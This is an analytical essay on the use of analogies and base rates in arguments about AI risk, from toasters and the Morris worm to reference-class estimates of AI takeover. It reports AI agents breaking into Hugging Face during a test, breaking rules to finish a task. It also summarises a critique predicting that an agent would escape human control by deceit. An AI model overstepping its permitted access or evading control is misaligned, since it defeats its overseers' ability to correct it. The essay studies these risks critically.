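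Physicists have treated analogies the way Norton recommends. In the 1930s they modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, and in 1939 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used the model to explain how a uranium nucleus splits. John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf later compared nuclei with drops in a textbook. In both, volume grows in proportion to the number of particles. But the particles in a nucleus obey quantum mechanics, while the molecules in a drop behave classically, and Blatt and Weisskopf suspected that the likeness was superficial. They tested the model by comparing its predictions with measurements, rather than by weighing the similarities against the differences.

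The liquid-drop model predicted the splitting of nuclei well but their energy levels poorly. It implies that a nucleus with Z protons and A particles in total becomes unstable when Z²/A reaches about 42. For the common form of uranium, this ratio is 92²/238, or about 36, which is close enough to the limit that a small disturbance could break the nucleus apart. The analogy was therefore good evidence about splitting and bad evidence about energy levels, a difference that asking whether a nucleus is "really like" a drop would have missed.

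Bartha accepts that there is no universal logic of analogy, but replies that Norton doesn't have one either, since he gives no method for finding the shared fact. His main objection is that in many respectable analogies nobody knows the shared fact yet. Atoms give off light only at certain frequencies. Some nineteenth-century physicists, among them George Stokes, thought that atoms might vibrate like tuning forks, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. The analogy was their only reason to expect such ratios, and the idea turned out to be wrong, but it was still sensible to look for them. By Norton's standard the physicists had no justification, because they had no independent support for a fact covering both atoms and tuning forks. Bartha thinks researchers often follow an analogy in the hope of finding such a fact.

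I find Bartha's objection convincing, but the two accounts are easy to combine because they suit different stages of an inquiry. Someone who doesn't yet know the shared fact can use Bartha's checks to arrive at a hypothesis to test. Once they know the fact, they should argue from it directly and can leave out the source, as Galileo could have left out the earth. Comparisons between AI and past events are mostly at the earlier stage, because nobody has found a law that covers both the training of a neural network and, for example, the growth of the human brain.

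### Suggesting, explaining and proving

People use analogies for several purposes, and an analogy that serves one of them well may be useless for another.

Darwin used an analogy to suggest a hypothesis. In an 1860 letter he wrote that the analogy with the breeding of domestic animals made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and that he then tested whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts. An analogy used this way can be wrong without doing much harm, provided that somebody tests it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a misleading analogy can also become entrenched, so that researchers start to construct data that fit it. Spectral lines are easy to measure, which kept the tuning-fork theory from becoming entrenched, but a theory about future machines is harder to check.

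Teachers use analogies to explain. A physics teacher may compare the current in a wire to water in a pipe. The equations do match:

voltage difference = current × resistance

pressure difference = flow × a constant

Comparing electricity to water in pipes helps a class understand it, but the teacher's evidence comes from measurements on wires. Pupils who forget this may expect electricity to leak out of a cut wire. Similarly, comparing the belief that AI will suddenly awaken to the old theory that marsh air causes malaria may make a point clearer, but facts about malaria aren't evidence about AI.

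An analogy can come close to a proof when the same equations govern both cases. Engineers have used water flowing through pipes to predict the stresses in a planned structure, and such predictions hold within the limits of the idealisation. But the predictions depend on the equations, which someone had to establish separately for the structure. No such equations connect AI with a loom, a species or a bomb, so an analogy with any of these cannot prove what AI will do.

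### The dispute over AI risk analogies

Writers on AI risk use many comparisons. *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Barnett, 2024) lists ten, including a superior alien species, an octopus, nuclear weapons, an engineered virus and the sorcerer's apprentice. Barnett accepts that a comparison can explain an idea or convey a mood, but he objects that listeners, and often speakers, treat these comparisons as arguments and come away with a detailed but false picture of how AI works. He would prefer detailed arguments about AI itself.

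Barnett's main example comes from a podcast on which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. She said that however well you raise it, it could tear off your face as an adult. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. He agrees that the chimpanzee analogy shows that an AI might develop aims its developers did not want, but he denies that it shows this is likely. He sees no reason to compare AI to a frightening animal rather than a friendly one.

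Barnett also accuses people who worry about AI of objecting to analogies selectively. He argues that they are quick to explain why AI is not like a toaster or Google Maps but examine their own comparisons less strictly. He says he meets far more objections when he compares AI to domesticated animals than he would if he compared it to aliens, though he admits his recollection is unreliable.

He is probably right about the habit, and people on both sides have it. People with limited time look hardest at arguments whose conclusions they reject. But an objection can be selective and still be correct. Cotra objected to the comparison with Google Maps because engineers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code to make it do that, whereas they don't produce AI systems that way. This is a difference in the vertical relation, since we trust Google Maps not to do something bizarre largely because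 people wrote its behaviour by hand.

A hand-reared chimpanzee sometimes attacks its owner, presumably because it inherited dispositions that served its ancestors in the wild and that a kind upbringing does not remove. A retriever hardly ever does so, because breeders chose the gentler dogs over many generations. In both cases the animal's behaviour depends on what an earlier process selected for and on whether later training can change it.

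On this point AI is in some ways closer to the retriever, because developers deliberately reward behaviour that people like. But a system can behave well in training and badly elsewhere, like the robot vacuum cleaner that heads for windows. Breeders had centuries to notice such failures, and they could overpower their animals. So we can't predict from either animal how an AI will turn out. The two comparisons do raise a good question that researchers can study directly in AI systems: when does selecting for good behaviour in training produce good behaviour in new situations?

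Some people who replied to Barnett deny that anyone can do without analogies. David Manheim pointed out that the advanced AI systems don't exist yet, so nobody can simply describe how they work. Barnett calls his own expectations a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", but Manheim argued that this appeal to intuition is just a less direct form of reasoning by analogy. When an analogy is open, at least everyone can see what the argument is. Barnett's picture of a future in which AIs are "born directly into our society" certainly calls children to mind, although he says it is deliberately evocative and not an argument.

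Manheim is right that every forecast assumes the future will resemble something we know, but some of these assumptions are better than others. Extending a trend in the measured performance of AI systems compares future AI with existing AI, which is a much closer match than a chimpanzee, and people can check each month whether the trend continues. The trend can still mislead them if its causes change.

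Chris Leong, another commenter, argued that most people need something concrete to hold on to. He suggested that writers who use an analogy should also present a plausible alternative and explain why theirs is better, or where between the two they think AI lies. This would address much of Barnett's complaint, since a reader who sees both the chimpanzee and retriever analogies is unlikely to mistake either for a theory of AI.

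A different reply is that we should judge a comparison by the point someone uses it to make. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and it doesn't matter that a field can't be tied like string. This fits the liquid drop analogy, which succeeded on one question and failed on another. It also clears up much of the disagreement about chimpanzees. A single chimpanzee is enough to show that a good upbringing does not guarantee good behaviour in animals, and to raise the question for AI, even though Cotra picked the example. But the choice of example matters a great deal if the claim is that AI will probably turn on its makers, because it may leave out many animals, such as retrievers, that never turned on their owners.

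Barnett now has a personal stake in the wider debate. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the website of the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answer the charge that their work will destroy the world. This stake does not weaken his point about the retriever.

### Questions to put to any analogy

These questions apply equally to comforting analogies and alarming ones.

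1. What is the conclusion, and does the speaker claim that it is possible, worth investigating or likely?
2. What produces the inferred feature in the source?
3. Does the target have those causes? Which of them does nobody know about yet?
4. Does any known difference break the link, or make the conclusion more likely?
5. Could someone choose an equally similar source and reach the opposite conclusion?
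6. Can you state the fact that the two cases are supposed to share without mentioning the source? If so, how could someone test it on the target?

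## What does it show that no earlier machine became an agent?

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will" (quoted in Shin (2023), *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). The line became a standard reply to people who fear that machines will come alive.

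Dawson, in *Argument analysis of Andreessen’s ‘AI Will Save the World’ article*, reproduces the passage around that line. Andreessen describes AI as mathematics and code that people build, own, use and control, and he calls the idea that it will develop a mind of its own "a superstitious handwave". Written out in steps, with an unstated premise about the past added, the argument runs:

1. No machine so far has come alive or acquired goals of its own.
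2. There is a reason for this. Living things have drives because evolution made them compete for billions of years, whereas people design machines as tools.
3. AI is a machine in the same sense.
4. So AI will not acquire goals of its own, and will not set out to harm anyone.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Andreessen said that natural selection is a long fight, so living things are wired for conflict, while a machine "has what we design into it". This makes his argument stronger than an appeal to the past alone, because it offers a reason why the toaster has no goals. Dawson objects to the last step of the argument because whether AI comes alive has no direct bearing on whether it could kill people, and a system without a will can still do things nobody wants.

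Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, compared AI to a ballpoint pen in a joke he posted online in 2023. In the joke, an engineer invents the pen, and alarmed onlookers demand a law against it because people could write hateful things with it. The joke is about misuse and hasty regulation. A pen does nothing until somebody picks it up, so comparing AI to a pen assumes, without giving a reason, that AI is a passive tool too.

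At a Meta event that June, LeCun spoke more directly about losing control of AI. According to Fortune's *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023), he dismissed the idea that people might accidentally build a superintelligent AI that escapes before they notice, saying this is "not the way anything works in the world". Belshaw (2026), in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, took from a LeCun keynote at the United Nations that fears about AI are still overblown. LeCun also makes more specific arguments, and a commenter in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* notes that he brings up earlier panics about technology to prepare listeners for them.

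People draw three different conclusions from the history of machines: that no machine can be an agent, that agency does not arise as a by-product of complexity, and that nobody should expect it to arise in AI without a special reason. These conclusions are easy to confuse. LeCun once called a "hard takeoff" (an extremely fast one) "utterly impossible". *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* replies that the most extreme version is very unlikely but not impossible.

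### What earlier machines did on their own

Machines have acted without step-by-step direction for more than two centuries.

| Machine | What it did without a person | Where that came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steam-engine governor (1788) | kept the engine near a set speed as its load changed | spinning weights that rose as the engine sped up, and partly closed the steam valve |
| Jacquard's loom (1804) | selected the threads to lift for each row of a pattern | punched cards that a designer had prepared; a weaver still drove the loom |
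| Automatic telephone exchange (1892) | connected calls without an operator | switches that moved in step with electrical pulses from the caller's telephone |
| Thermostat (1880s) | turned the heating on and off | a temperature sensor and the setting on a dial |
| Autopilot (1914) | kept an aircraft level | gyroscopes linked to the controls |
| Morris worm (1988) | copied itself to thousands of computers | a student's instructions, one of which misfired |
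| Deep Blue, a chess computer (1997) | chose the moves that beat the world champion | a search through some 200 million positions a second, which it scored by rules that its engineers had tuned |
| Trading programs in the "flash crash" (2010) | sold shares and futures into a falling market | rules that separate firms had written, reacting to one another's trades |
| AlphaZero, a chess program (2017) | beat one of the strongest existing chess programs | the rules of chess, and training on millions of games against itself |

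None of the earlier machines in the table suddenly acquired a will of its own, but some did have goals. The chess programs pursue a goal over many moves and choose each move by considering how the opponent could reply, so they are agents, although only on a chessboard. AlphaZero's programmers defined winning but did not write down how to judge a position, which the program learned through training.

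Some machines in the table also did things nobody intended. Some governors made an engine alternately speed up and slow down instead of holding a steady speed, and in 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out mathematically when this happens. The worm and the trading programs caused much more trouble.

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on 2 November 1988. It spread across the early internet through flaws in common software and easily guessed passwords. On reaching a computer, the worm checked whether another copy was already running. Morris expected administrators to fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he had the new copy stay anyway about one time in seven. That rate was so high that many machines became too slow to use. A computer that the worm reached 70 times would have ended up with about ten extra copies. The usual estimate is that the worm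 infected 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. According to an investigation by two American regulators, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the original program sell faster, even as the price fell. The Dow Jones index of leading American shares was at one point nearly 1,000 points down on the day, but it regained much of the loss within about twenty minutes. Researchers still disagree about how much the fund manager's program contributed to the crash.

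The worm and the trading programs got out of hand without having a will, so "AI has no will" does not imply "AI will not get out of hand". A sceptic can fairly reply that people regained control both times. Programmers analysed the worm and closed the holes it used within days, and a five-second pause in futures trading helped to stop the fall in prices. But the programs could not respond to these measures in new ways. The worm had a fixed set of ways into computers and could no longer spread once administrators blocked them. A system would not need a will to look for another way in, and one that could do so would be harder to stop.

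### "No machine can be an agent"

In *Top 10 Reasons AI Will Never Become Superintelligence*, Briggs draws the boldest conclusion, that computer models lack intellect, agency and will, and that this will never change. He argues that a computer is a collection of switches and differs only in degree from a wooden abacus or a mechanical adding machine. He adds that speed makes no difference, since a computer that ticks once a day passes through the same states as one that ticks billions of times a second, and nobody would call the slow one alive.

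The table below compares an abacus with a computer that runs an AI agent:

| Abacus (source) | Computer running an AI agent (target) | Does it bear on agency? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| stores numbers as positions of beads | stores numbers as states of switches | no |
| a person moves every bead | the program moves from one step to the next by itself | yes |
| the result changes nothing until somebody reads it | the result of one command helps to determine the next | yes, this is what makes a system an agent |
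| has no experiences, as far as anyone knows | philosophers and scientists disagree | only if agency requires experience |

Briggs is right about the row on switches, but the differences are in the rows that matter. His example of the slow computer also weakens his argument. A chess program that ran one step a day would choose the same moves and would still be playing to win. Its speed would affect only how long the game took. Speed still matters in practice, because people have less time to notice a mistake when an agent does a month's work overnight.

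He could reply that choosing moves is not real agency, because there is no mind behind it. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as giddy with excitement. The neuroscientist Anil Seth made a similar argument in response, as Roberts reports in *Why AI Isn’t Conscious*, saying that agents are lines of code and do not feel, think or want things. "Lines of code" describes the harness better than the model, since no programmer wrote the weights. Seth may still be right that the agents have no mind. But he also said that AI companies urgently need to "massively improve" their testing and containment, so he doesn't treat the lack of a mind as a guarantee of safety.

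Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, likewise denies that AI can be conscious. Yet he describes controlling something more capable than all of humanity as "an immense challenge", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI bots become conscious?* (2026).

The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* argues the opposite, that it matters whether a machine really wants anything. It criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of halting the development of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win depends on how readers define the word. The Hinternet objects that the answer affects what people should predict.

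Whether a machine has feelings matters for some predictions. A being with feelings might come to resent its makers, and nothing about choosing good chess moves suggests that Stockfish will. But anyone can predict that Stockfish will defend its king without settling whether it cares. The worry about AI agents is mostly about actions like this, such as getting around an obstacle to finish a task. So the claim that no machine can be an agent is either false or only restricts how the word "agent" is used.

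### "Agency does not arise as a by-product of complexity"

In a story by Arthur C. Clarke, the telephone network wakes up in 1975. The real network has since grown to connect billions of devices without showing any sign of a will.

Complexity made AT&T's long-distance telephone network fragile but did not give it a purpose. On 15 January 1990, one of its switching centres in New York reset itself after a minor fault. When it came back, its messages triggered a programming error in other centres, which then reset themselves too. The fault spread through the company's 114 long-distance centres, and about half of all attempted calls failed over the next nine hours. Engineers traced the error to a misplaced instruction in a recent update.

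| Telephone network (source) | Large AI model (target) | Could it explain goals? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| has a vast number of connected parts | the same | not by itself |
| engineers specified what each part does | training sets the weights, and nobody specifies each one | yes, it leaves room for behaviour that nobody chose |
| engineers improved it at carrying calls | developers reward it for completing tasks | yes |
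| acquired no goals | ? | the feature to infer |

On complexity alone the analogy is a good one. The telephone network had what the stories said was enough, and nothing woke up. Other large systems, such as power grids, give the same result. If someone claims that an AI model will acquire a will once it is big enough, these cases count against the claim, and the claim has no comparable cases in its favour. (Brains are complex and belong to agents, but evolution shaped them for running a body, so they are not examples of complexity alone.)

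The table also shows that this settles little. People make large AI models differently from telephone networks, and goals may come from that process. The robot vacuum cleaner that heads for windows is a very simple device, but the way it learned gave it a goal that nobody intended.

LeCun's own plans fit this distinction. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes machines that predict the results of possible actions and choose the actions with the lowest predicted cost. An intrinsic cost module fixes what counts as costly, somewhat as pain and hunger do for an animal. So LeCun thinks machines can be agents and wants to build one, and he expects its goals to be the ones that engineers put in.

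*LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts that engineers would write the cost module but disputes that they know what to put in it. It argues that a machine built on LeCun's rough ideas would probably have a motive to escape human control, by deceit if necessary. Critics can question that prediction, since nobody has built the machine. The critique also argues that no one has yet found a cost function that gives strong reason to expect a machine to be both controllable and good at hard intellectual work. Neither LeCun nor his critic expects agency to come from size, but they disagree about what happens when people build it on purpose.

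### What a toaster lacks

The remaining conclusion is that people should expect AI, like other machines, to continue having no goals of its own unless there is a special reason to think otherwise. This is weaker than the claim that no machine can be an agent. One way to test it is to ask why a toaster has no goals.

Pressing a toaster's lever lowers the bread and closes a circuit. The wires heat up, and after a set time a catch releases and the bread pops up. A basic toaster does only this one job, and the result can't change how it does it, because the timer runs the same way whether the bread is pale, burnt or missing.

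| Toaster (source) | AI agent that developers trained to complete tasks (target) | Does it explain the toaster's lack of goals? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| is not alive | the same | no, AlphaZero is not alive and plays for checkmate |
| did not evolve by natural selection | the same | in part, it explains why a toaster has no hunger or rivals |
| has one fixed action | can take many actions through its tools | yes |
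| takes no account of the result | receives each result before it chooses the next action | yes |
| nobody trained it | developers rewarded it for finished tasks | yes |

The traits that a toaster and an AI agent share, such as not being alive and not having evolved, explain the least about agency. A potted fern is alive, yet it makes no plans. Evolution, the cause Andreessen named, accounts well for the drive to dominate rivals, but a system can have a goal without having evolved, because developers can train one into it or a user can state one. Whether AI systems could acquire anything like a survival instinct without evolution is a separate dispute, in which LeCun has taken part.

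In *Screaming in a windowless van*, Brown summarises an explanation of this by an AI engineer writing as "Sam". In a system that learns by reinforcement, one set of numbers represents the current situation and another represents the actions the system might take. Over tens of millions of trials, a further network tracks which actions brought the system closer to its goal, and this shapes what it does next. Sam suggests thinking of the resulting policy as the system's internal motivation. The designers choose the reward but not the steps the system learns for getting it, and some of those steps may be unwelcome.

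Sam himself doesn't believe in superhuman AI. He argues that such training converges only in narrow settings such as simple video games, because the real world is too large and varied. That was a serious objection to systems that learn everything from rewards, but in current agents, reinforcement learning starts from a pre-trained model that can already read instructions and write code. These agents now carry out long software projects, which are far more varied than a video game, so the objection no longer supports the toaster comparison.

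Andreessen's phrase "what we design into it" fits an older kind of AI much better than it fits language models. According to the Los Angeles Times, Doug Lenat's team on the Cyc project assembled more than 1.4 million assertions about the everyday world, including what happens to a piece of wood when someone smashes it. Anyone who wondered why Cyc drew a conclusion could look for the assertions behind it. People design a language model's training, but they don't write its behaviour line by line. To the extent that they do design an agent, they design it to pursue goals.

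Andreessen also argues against the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. He told Stratechery that the machine would have to be clever enough to defeat every safeguard yet stupid enough to care about nothing but paperclips. He added that existing language models can already discuss moral questions well. His interviewer, Ben Thompson, suggested that Andreessen was himself separating intelligence from drives, since he expects machines to be more intelligent than people but to have no drive at all. Andreessen did not really answer this. If intelligence can come without human drives, it can presumably also come with unusual ones, and being able to argue well about morality doesn't guarantee acting on the conclusion.

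Thompson then asked Andreessen what evidence would change his mind. Andreessen asked in reply whether today's systems were seizing control of their computers and "declaring themselves emperor of earth". No system had done so in 2023, and none has since. But this is a poor test, because a system could fail it only by doing something catastrophic. A more useful test is whether agents ever break rules to finish a task, and the break-in at Hugging Face suggests that some do. The break-in also weakens LeCun's 2023 assurance that people would test powerful systems thoroughly in sandboxes before releasing them, because the agents broke in during a test.

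### When "it has never happened" was wrong, and when it was right

According to Gizmodo, LeCun said in 2023 that regulating AI then would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. This comparison fits poorly with the toaster analogy, because it implies that future AI may differ from today's as much as a jet differs from no aircraft at all. The history of flight also includes a well-known expert who trusted past failures too much.

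In articles published in 1901 and 1903, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces would make a practical flying machine. The record supported him. Inventors had failed for centuries, the glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died in a crash in 1896, and Samuel Langley's powered machine fell into the Potomac River on 8 December 1903. Nine days later the Wright brothers made four flights in North Carolina, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

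Newcomb had a physical argument as well. If a designer enlarges a machine without changing its shape or materials, its weight grows with the cube of its length, but its wing area grows only with the square. Each square metre of wing therefore has to carry more:

weight ÷ wing area ∝ length

This is correct, but it doesn't rule out flight. The lift from each square metre of wing grows with the square of the speed, so a machine twice as long needs to fly only about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2). That takes a powerful, light engine, and petrol engines were improving quickly. Designers could also change the shape and use light frames covered in cloth. The Wrights used gliders to work out how to steer and balance, then added an engine. The earlier failures were good evidence about machines without enough power or control, but much weaker evidence about a machine that had both.

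The physicist Ernest Rutherford made a similar mistake about atomic energy. In September 1933 he told a meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting useful energy by splitting atoms were "moonshine". He had sound reasons. Physicists could split a lithium nucleus by hitting it with a proton, and each split released far more energy than the proton carried, but nearly all protons missed. In round numbers, if each proton carries half a million electronvolts, one in a hundred million splits a nucleus, and each split releases 17 million electronvolts, then physicists put in about three million times as much energy as they get out.

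Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech. He later said that he was crossing a street when it occurred to him that if an element's nuclei each released two neutrons when struck by one, the process would supply its own projectiles, and the waste in Rutherford's method would not matter. Szilard did not know of any such element. Chemists in Berlin found evidence at the end of 1938 that uranium nuclei split, and a reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction in December 1942. Rutherford had been right about protons, but his conclusion also covered methods nobody had tried.

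These cases are famous because the experts were wrong, so they give a misleading impression of how often such experts are wrong. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines. Inventors have kept proposing them, and none has worked. The law of conservation of energy, which physicists established in the 19th century, explains why no design can produce energy from nothing.

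Sometimes a past record continues to hold even though no law of nature requires it. In July 2023, researchers in South Korea claimed that a material called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. No known material had done this, although no law of physics forbids it. Within weeks, other laboratories found that the claim was wrong. Anyone who had rejected it based on the record alone would have been right, and would probably have been right about most such announcements.

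Where AI resembles earlier machines, we should still presume that it won't become an agent. If someone claims that a leaf-sorting program has begun to pursue a plan of its own, the sensible first response is disbelief. But it would be just as wrong to dismiss the record because AI is different, since everything new differs from the past in some way. The difference has to explain why earlier machines didn't become agents, as a lack of engine power explains why early attempts at flight failed. Training AI to complete tasks, and running it in a harness that lets the results of one action guide the next, are differences of this kind.

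So only one of the three conclusions holds, which is that agency does not arise from complexity alone. The default applies to toasters and programs like them, but not to systems that people build to be agents. No comparable law rules out agency in machines, and chess programs already have it in a narrow form. The record gives much less guidance on whether an agent built on purpose will also acquire goals its builders did not intend, because AlphaZero is the only machine in it that learned anything.

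## Which past cases should count, and what base rate do they give?

No machine on record has acquired a will of its own, and that should make us less inclined to expect it of AI. How much less depends on the reference class, which is the set of past cases we compare AI to, and on the base rate, which is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. If 3 of the 60 bridges with a certain design cracked within ten years, the base rate is 5%, and an engineer can start from that figure when estimating the risk for another bridge of that design.

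### Forecasting from the record

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. The members' estimates of how long the work would take centred on about two years. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. *Major projects* (2013) reproduces his answer, which was that about 40% had given up and that he could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also thought his own team was slightly below average, yet moments earlier he had given much the same estimate as everyone else. According to *The outside view*, the team delivered its textbook after eight years, and nobody ever used it.

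Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, distinguished the inside view, which starts from the plan and the details of the case, from the outside view, which starts from what happened in similar cases. They argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. In a passage that Freitas-Groff quotes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), they added that if people apply both methods with equal skill, the outside view is much more likely to be realistic. Freitas-Groff also cites Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments. Tetlock and Dan Gardner observed that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it.

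The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005, and *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes an early use, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected the line to cost £320 million. Consultants compared it with earlier rail projects and concluded that the city would need about £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. The line that opened in 2014 was shorter than planned and cost £776 million. The outside view had raised the estimate, but by far too little.

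These successes come from textbooks and railways, where forecasters have many past cases that closely resemble the new one. *Taboo “Outside View”* warns that people use this method's reputation to justify much looser ones, such as averaging a few analogies with weights chosen by intuition. Tetlock never recommended that. Before we take an outside view of AI, we need to know how much we can learn from a list of past machines.

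### What a clean record is worth

Suppose someone lists 20 machines, none of which acquired a will. The observed rate is 0 out of 20, but that doesn't show that the chance for the next machine is zero. A new driver who has had no accident in 20 trips could still have one on the next trip.

A common way to deal with this is to start with a prior, an assumption about the rate before looking at the cases. One standard choice is the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. In practice, it adds one imaginary case to the list and counts it as half a success and half a failure:

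expected chance for the next case = (successes + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1)

Here n is the number of real cases, and a "success" is any occurrence of the outcome, welcome or not. With no successes in 20 cases, the chance is 0.5 ÷ 21, or about 2.4%. With none in 81 cases, it is 0.5 ÷ 82, or about 0.61%.

A second calculation shows how high the true rate could be without making the clean record very surprising. If each machine had a chance p of acquiring a will, independently of the others, the chance that none of them did would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1% gives:

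p = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

If each machine awakens with probability p, the chance of seeing no awakenings falls to 1% when p is about 21% for 20 machines, or about 5.5% for 81. If the true rate were one in five, a run of 20 machines without an awakening would happen slightly more than 1% of the time.

Both results depend on n, which depends on how someone counts past cases. The table below applies the formulas to several ways of counting the same history. "The earlier table" refers to the list of nine machines, from the steam-engine governor to AlphaZero, that people cite or could cite as precedents.

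| What someone counts | n | Expected chance for the next case | Rate above which the clean record would be less than 1% likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| machines in the earlier table that learned their behaviour (only AlphaZero) | 1 | 25% | 99% |
| all the machines in the earlier table | 9 | 5% | 40% |
| a longer list | 20 | 2.4% | 21% |
| a much longer list | 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| every thermostat separately, if there have been a billion | 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 2 billion | about 1 in 220 million |

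The last row is absurd because thermostats work in much the same way, so we learn almost nothing from the billionth that we didn't learn from the first. The same objection applies, less obviously, to the longer lists. A loom, a telephone exchange and a toaster all run through a fixed sequence that somebody designed, so a list of 81 such machines may contain only a handful of independent tests.

The choice of prior has a smaller effect. If we instead start by assuming that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the expected chance after 20 clean cases is 1 in 22, or 4.5%, nearly double the earlier figure.

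The choice of outcome can matter even more. None of the nine machines acquired a will, which gives a base rate of 5%. But two of them, the Morris worm and the trading programs of the flash crash, did serious damage by acting in ways nobody intended. Counting those two gives 2.5 ÷ 10, or 25%. A sceptic and a worried person can therefore reach different figures from the same nine machines without either making an arithmetic error. Neither figure is a forecast for AI, because the machines were chosen as illustrations, not drawn at random from the history of technology.

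### Does AI come from the same barrel?

The formulas work only if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones. Cases are exchangeable if, before learning how any of them turned out, we would have no reason to bet differently on one than on another. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this to drawing balls from a barrel. If many balls have been drawn from one barrel and nearly all were white, the next is probably white too, and we don't need to know how the balls got there.

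His example is a study of Japanese students, who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. Asked when they usually finished such work, the students said one day before the deadline. They would have predicted better by repeating that answer and ignoring their plans for this essay, because whatever had delayed them before would probably delay them again.

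Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about whether AI is such a case on a mailing list in 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) held that an outside view needs data that are close to separate draws from a single source, and that no such data exist for the arrival of AI. He wrote that everything else is analogy, and that people tend to choose their analogies after deciding what the result should be. Hanson (2005) replied under the same title that looser comparisons can also be useful. For the situation Yudkowsky described, he proposed a reference class made up of the occasions when someone predicted an event and said it was too different from anything before it to be compared.

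Hanson's class is ingenious because anyone who insists that AI is unique puts it in the class. But getting a base rate from it would require a list of cases, and the surviving record is a poor sample because people tend to retell the striking ones. Suppose experts have declared 200 inventions impossible and were wrong about 10 of them. If popular histories mention 9 of the mistakes and only 5 of the 190 correct verdicts, a reader who counts those 14 cases will conclude that experts are wrong 64% of the time, when the true rate is 5%. The same kind of selection affects the stories about Newcomb and flight, Rutherford and atomic energy, and prophets whose predictions came true.

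We don't have to treat AI as either fully exchangeable with earlier machines or completely unrelated to them. We can give a probability to each view and combine the results:

chance = q × (chance if AI is like the earlier machines) + (1 − q) × (chance if it is not)

Let q be our confidence that AI belongs with the earlier machines. Suppose q is 90% and the list has 20 machines, which gives a chance of 2.4% if AI belongs with them. If it doesn't, we would have no idea, so we would say 50%. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 2.4% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 7%. Lengthening the list to 81 machines reduces this only to about 5.5%, while keeping 20 machines and lowering q to 50% raises it to 26%.

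The 50% in this example reflects ignorance, and someone who sees no way for a machine to acquire a will might use 5% instead, which lowers the total to below 3%. Whichever figure people choose, adding more looms and toasters to the list helps little. It is more useful to examine whether training a system to complete tasks, and running it in a loop that feeds back the results, puts it in a different barrel.

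### Six reference classes and a very wide range

Even without a perfect match, a forecaster can try several reference classes and see how far they agree. Freitas-Groff did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses people. He estimated the chance that it would cause human extinction and the share of people's resources that it would come to control, but he did not ask whether it would acquire a will. The table gives his ranges for the first fifty years.

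| Reference class | Extinction or an equivalent failure | Control of resources or an equivalent change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| newly dominant species | 0 to 67% of other species | up to 50% of resources |
| other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids | 0 to 0.056% | not estimated |
| governments and companies | not estimated | 4.7% to 50% of resources |
| earlier inventions | 0.61% to 6.3% | 1.25% to 17.8% chance of transforming the world |
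| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.10% | 34% to 69% of the economy |
| defective products | almost 0 to 58.5% | not estimated |

Freitas-Groff combined the classes in various ways and estimated the chance of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. His estimates for the share of resources under AI control ranged from 5% to 60%. He concluded that the risk is not a far-fetched possibility that matters only because the stakes are high. However, he also concluded that most reference classes do not support a chance of extinction above 50%.

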